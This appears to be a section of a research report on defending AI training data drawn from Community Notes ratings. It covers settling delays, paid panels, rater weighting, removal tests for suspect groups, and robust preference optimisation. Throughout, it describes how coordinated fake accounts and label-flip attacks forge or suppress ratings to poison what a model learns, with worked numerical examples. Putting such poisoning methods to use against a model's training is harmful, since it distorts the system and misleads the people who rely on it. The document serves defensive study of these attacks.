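The Supernotes system would be a good place to test this, because De and colleagues have released their code. Researchers could add simulated coordinated raters to one subject, retrain the model that predicts ratings and measure how often the system selects a different draft. They could then compare the drafts it selects on that subject with those it selects on unrelated subjects.

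## Which defences suit AI training data?

AI developers can often use checks that take days or leave many notes undecided, because training data can usually wait for weeks and doesn't need a label for every note. Such checks don't suit a live platform, where a fact-check has to appear within hours to be much use. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours.

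There is little evidence that such checks work. The closest tests measure changes in note scores or use other kinds of preference data, so it is unclear how well any defence would protect an AI system trained on forged bridging ratings.

Systems that learn continuously from feedback can't wait. For example, a two-week delay would defeat the purpose of the Community Writer's Recent Context Rejector, which depends on the latest ratings. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns from one human comparison at a time while an adversary reverses some of the answers. They weight the comparisons by uncertainty and prove a limit of roughly this form:

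*total loss ≤ A × √(number of comparisons) + B × (number of reversed answers)*

A and B depend on the task. If an adversary reverses one in every hundred answers, quadrupling the number of comparisons doubles the first part but quadruples the second. The guarantee is therefore much more useful against a brief campaign than against a continuous one. It also assumes a linear reward and a known limit on the number of reversed answers.

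### Waiting for scores to settle

Waiting before using a note's status as a training label protects against campaigns that affect the note only briefly. Nearly a third of the displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed later disappeared, so a model trained on each note's status on the day it appeared would learn from many labels that didn't last.

A developer could also wait a few months for X to find and suspend fake accounts, then recalculate old scores without their ratings. X locks a note's public status after two weeks, but the developer can still use a different label for training.

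Waiting doesn't help if nobody finds the accounts, or if a brigade keeps a note hidden permanently. It also makes the data older, which matters little for a model that is learning to write neutrally, but more for one that is learning which rumours need a note. Chuai and colleagues' figure shows that early labels are unstable, but it doesn't measure how much a trained model would gain from later ones.

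### Solicited ratings and paid panels

X uses solicited ratings to check a note's overall score. A developer could instead train only on solicited ratings. Unlike X's check, this would also help against suppression, because it would exclude a brigade's unsolicited "not helpful" votes from the data.

Using only solicited ratings discards most ratings, which is less of a problem for training than for publishing notes. Four solicited ratings are too few to score one note reliably, but the kind of reward model that Li and colleagues propose predicts individual ratings and can combine what it learns from many notes. Ten thousand notes with four solicited ratings each would provide 40,000 examples. A manipulator who controls a large share of the accounts that respond could still distort these examples. Selvam and colleagues don't report testing solicited ratings as training data.

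A paid, randomly drawn panel would be more independent of the platform. The developer would ask its members to rate a sample of notes, then would compare the resulting scores with the platform's. Members would first have to rate some older notes so that the algorithm could place each member on the main line of disagreement. The comparison could reveal forged agreement and suppression, even if the accounts responsible had left no suspicious pattern.

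The sample has to cover each subject well. In the earlier example, a group forged 100 of the 200 labels about fire stations in a training set of 10,000. A random check of 500 notes would include only about five with forged labels, which could easily pass for ordinary disagreement. If the panel instead checked 50 of the fire-station notes, about 25 would have forged labels, and the problem would be hard to miss.

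With 26 raters per note, checking those 50 notes would take 1,300 ratings. At Selvam and colleagues' price of $0.05 for ten seconds of work, this would cost $65, or about $1,170 if raters spent a more careful three minutes on each rating. Repeating the three-minute check for 50 subjects would cost about $58,500. A large AI company could afford this, though perhaps a volunteer project could not.

People who volunteer to rate fact-checks may differ from the general public, so a gap between the two scores wouldn't prove manipulation. The developer would need to look for subjects where the gap is unusually large. Panel members could also be careless or take bribes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody knows the right one. These schemes could discourage carelessness, but a campaign could offer members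 more than they would lose by lying.

De and colleagues choose Supernotes with a simulated jury, whose votes are predicted by a model trained on the platform's ratings. The jury therefore can't substitute for a panel. If forged ratings have trained the model to predict that critics of the mayor like insulting notes, its votes will contain the same error.

### Limiting how much raters and groups can change

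Some methods give each rater a different amount of influence. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater to the Community Notes model:

*predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + (rater sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor)*

After the model accounts for a person's leniency and viewpoint, some variation in their ratings remains. The person has a lot of influence on the note intercept if that variation follows the estimated quality of notes, and little if it looks like noise.

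Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. It also substantially reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks added to the real data. In fully synthetic data, a randomly chosen good rater had higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time.

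These are some of the best results for any defence on bridging-based scores, but none of them involved training an AI system. Like X's filter for unreliable raters, the method has no outside measure of quality, so a large enough group could shift the standard it applies. Accounts with a convincing history might also earn a high sensitivity.

Alimohammadi and colleagues instead give more weight to raters whose votes a model can easily predict from the note and the rater's leniency and viewpoint. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. This method predicted held-out ratings better than X's algorithm did. Goyal and colleagues reject this weighting because a rigid partisan is also easy to predict. Their objection is persuasive if the aim is to measure a note's quality, since a method can predict votes well without measuring quality well.

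The developer of a training set can also cap a group's total influence, because all the labels are visible at once. The developer can count how many labels would change without the same few accounts. If nine accounts had decided 100 labels, the developer could keep ten of those labels and discard the rest. But very active honest volunteers may also decide many labels, and a group that swaps accounts often could stay below the cap.

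### Removing a suspect group

A developer can test whether a group matters by recalculating the scores without it. In the fire-station example without penalties, eight supporters of the mayor like the insulting note and eight critics don't. Eight more accounts on the critics' side, which often vote together, raise the note's intercept from 0.16 to 0.41. The higher score would count as success under a reward that uses only the intercept and a cut-off of 0.40.

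Removing the eight accounts returns the score from 0.41 to 0.16, and this drop of 0.25 is large enough to exclude the label from training. If the developer instead removed eight accounts at random from the sixteen on the critics' side, the score would average 0.41 and typically differ from that by about 0.06. Only one of the 12,870 possible choices would bring it down to 0.16.

But we can't tell who is fake from the size of the change. Removing the eight real critics, who also voted together, would raise the score from 0.41 to 0.66, an equally large change in the opposite direction. Suspicion of a group therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as its votes on other notes or a message that assigned the target.

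The developer could then retrain the AI system without the group's ratings and give both versions the same posts. If only the original version writes insulting notes about the mayor's critics, the group's ratings are probably responsible. Training results vary by chance, so a fair test would include versions trained without random groups of raters of similar size and activity. The test would catch a group that had shifted many labels slightly without deciding any of them. However, each comparison requires another training run, and the test can't find groups that nobody suspects.

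X already recalculates note scores without suspicious ratings, but the retraining step seems untested on bridging-based scores. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) applied a removal test to ratings of AI agents on three blockchains. It flagged reviewers who shared a funding source, and they made up between 59.2% and 90.6% of all reviewers. Removing their ratings often left an agent with no valid ratings from which to calculate a corrected score. A training set can tolerate some of these gaps, but an AI system trained on it might learn very little about the subjects that manipulators target most.

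### When the suspect group is a real minority

The eight accounts that like the fire-station note might belong to real firefighters. They usually side with the mayor's critics but know from their work that no station has closed, and they tolerate the insult. They vote together on other notes about the fire service because they share knowledge of it. The removal test would produce the same drop to 0.16, and the developer would discard their agreement as forged.

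The test can also lead a developer to discard a legitimate objection. Suppose eight supporters and eight critics like a note that describes a religious minority inaccurately. Nine members of that minority, whose other votes place them with the critics, rate it not helpful. The score falls from 0.66 to just under 0.40. If the developer mistakes them for a brigade and removes their votes, the score returns to 0.66. The AI system then learns that people on both sides like notes of this kind, and may write more of them.

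In September 2022, Community Notes started treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability. It began to score contributors on how often their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and this score affected whether they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the main line of disagreement then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained also moved closer to the centre, with their average distance from it falling from 0.522 to 0.413.

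Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the start of October, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so new members don't fully explain the change. The drop is consistent with people hiding their disagreement to protect their standing. But Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, so the policy may not be the only cause.

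A developer can reduce the pressure to conform by keeping training weights separate from contributors' standing on the platform. Leaving out a doubtful label is also safer than replacing it with the score calculated without the group, because the replacement teaches the AI system that the group's objection was wrong. Leaving labels out still reduces the group's influence, so the developer should check which communities and subjects lose the most.

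### Lower rewards for thin support

A reward can also reflect how much evidence there is from each side. *Community Notes by X* describes a precedent in which the platform repeatedly recalculates a note's score after adding extreme ratings from imaginary raters. The platform then uses the low end of the resulting scores to decide whether the note is helpful.

For example, eight supporters and eight critics might like one note, while eight supporters and only one critic like another. Without penalties, both notes score 0.66. Adding one imaginary "not helpful" vote from the critics' side to each note lowers the first score to 0.60 and the second to 0.41. If the reward used these lower scores, the AI system would learn less from the note that only one critic had seen.

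This adjustment works against a forger who relies on one or two accounts, but it does very little against the eight accounts in the earlier example, because they make the support look broad. One imaginary vote lowers the score of the note in that example by less than 0.02. The adjustment also reduces the reward for accurate notes on subjects that one camp rarely sees. X used it to decide which notes to publish, so its use there doesn't show how it would affect what an AI system learns to write.

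### Keeping records so that labels can be withdrawn

A developer may discover manipulation only after training. To correct it, the developer needs records of which ratings produced each label, when people cast them and which versions of the AI system were trained on the label. If X later identified the nine accounts that had forged 100 fire-station labels, the developer could use these records to find those labels without searching all 10,000.

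The developer should recalculate the labels instead of deleting every label the accounts voted on. If each account had rated 100 other notes to build its history, deletion could remove up to 900 labels that didn't depend on the accounts' votes. Deletion would also let manipulators destroy good labels by voting on them.

The developer would then have to retrain the model on the corrected labels, which may be expensive. The records also need to show which notes came from which model, because a model's notes can end up in its successor's training data. Detailed records reduce privacy, since they preserve a long history of each person's political judgements.

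### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Other methods aim to limit the damage from false labels without identifying who supplied them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides them into two broad groups. Some assume a particular pattern of errors, such as a known share of reversed labels, which may be unrealistic. Others are designed for the worst case, which can make them too cautious.

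Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study a method that trains an AI system on pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the one people preferred. In their simplified model, the damage from reversing a label depends on how different the two answers are. A developer can therefore calculate the possible damage before training, without knowing which labels are false. Their defence removes the *K* pairs that could do the most damage, or gives them less weight.

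For any set of up to *K* reversed labels, there is a proven limit on how far the trained model can end up from one trained on clean data. The proof assumes a simple type of model whose parameters stay within a fixed range. The guarantee no longer applies if the developer sets *K* too low, but setting it too high makes training lose more good data than necessary.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels, choosing those that could do the most damage. They measured how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. The distance was 0.155 with ordinary training, 0.064 when they reduced the weight of the riskiest pairs and 0.018 when they removed those pairs. This test favours the defence, because the attack targeted exactly the pairs that the defence removes.

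The benefit was much smaller when the attacker chose labels to push the model towards a particular goal. With the same additional penalty in both cases, removing the riskiest pairs reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. When the attacker reversed fewer labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. It might also miss a campaign about one subject, since 100 forged labels about fire stations may not be among the 100 pairs with the largest differences.

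Even a proven guarantee can be weak. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which covers AI agents that learn together, proves a limit on error that grows with the square root of the share of data that is corrupted. Reducing that share from 4% to 1% would only halve the limit.

### Making it pointless to lie

A training method is "strategyproof" if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows why some existing methods are not strategyproof.

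In a version of their example, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25, and the second loses 0.5.

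Preventing all such lies can make the results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can do *k* times worse than the best possible result. With 100 raters, it might achieve only 1% of the available benefit in the worst case.

One proposed compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each quality. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimates the data allow. Raters can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more ratings. With enough raters and enough ratings from each, the result also approaches the best possible one.

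However, one part of the error limit grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each person must supply four times as many ratings to keep this part the same. That would be hard on Community Notes, where the average rater has cast only about 140 votes. The method also assumes that the AI system can adjust each quality independently, and its guarantee covers a single person who lies, not a coalition or an operator with nine accounts.

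*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that are fully strategyproof under a simpler model of preferences. One rule picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. A single AI system can reproduce this rule's average result. In the worst case, the rule achieves almost none of the possible benefit, because it can follow a majority's weak preference over a minority's very strong one. The loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

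Such a rule wouldn't prevent Sybil attacks. Someone who controls 10 of 100 accounts would decide about 10% of the questions, even if every account reported its owner's real preferences. The rule also doesn't require agreement between opposing camps, so a developer who adopted it would give up the main purpose of a bridging-based score.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how a developer could set a minimum level of benefit for each person or group. This could protect a minority whose views a removal test might otherwise erase. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the minimum prevented severe losses but lowered the average benefit. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. A group of fake accounts could exploit the minimum by claiming extreme preferences, so the developer would still need to check whether the accounts asking for protection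 belonged to real people.
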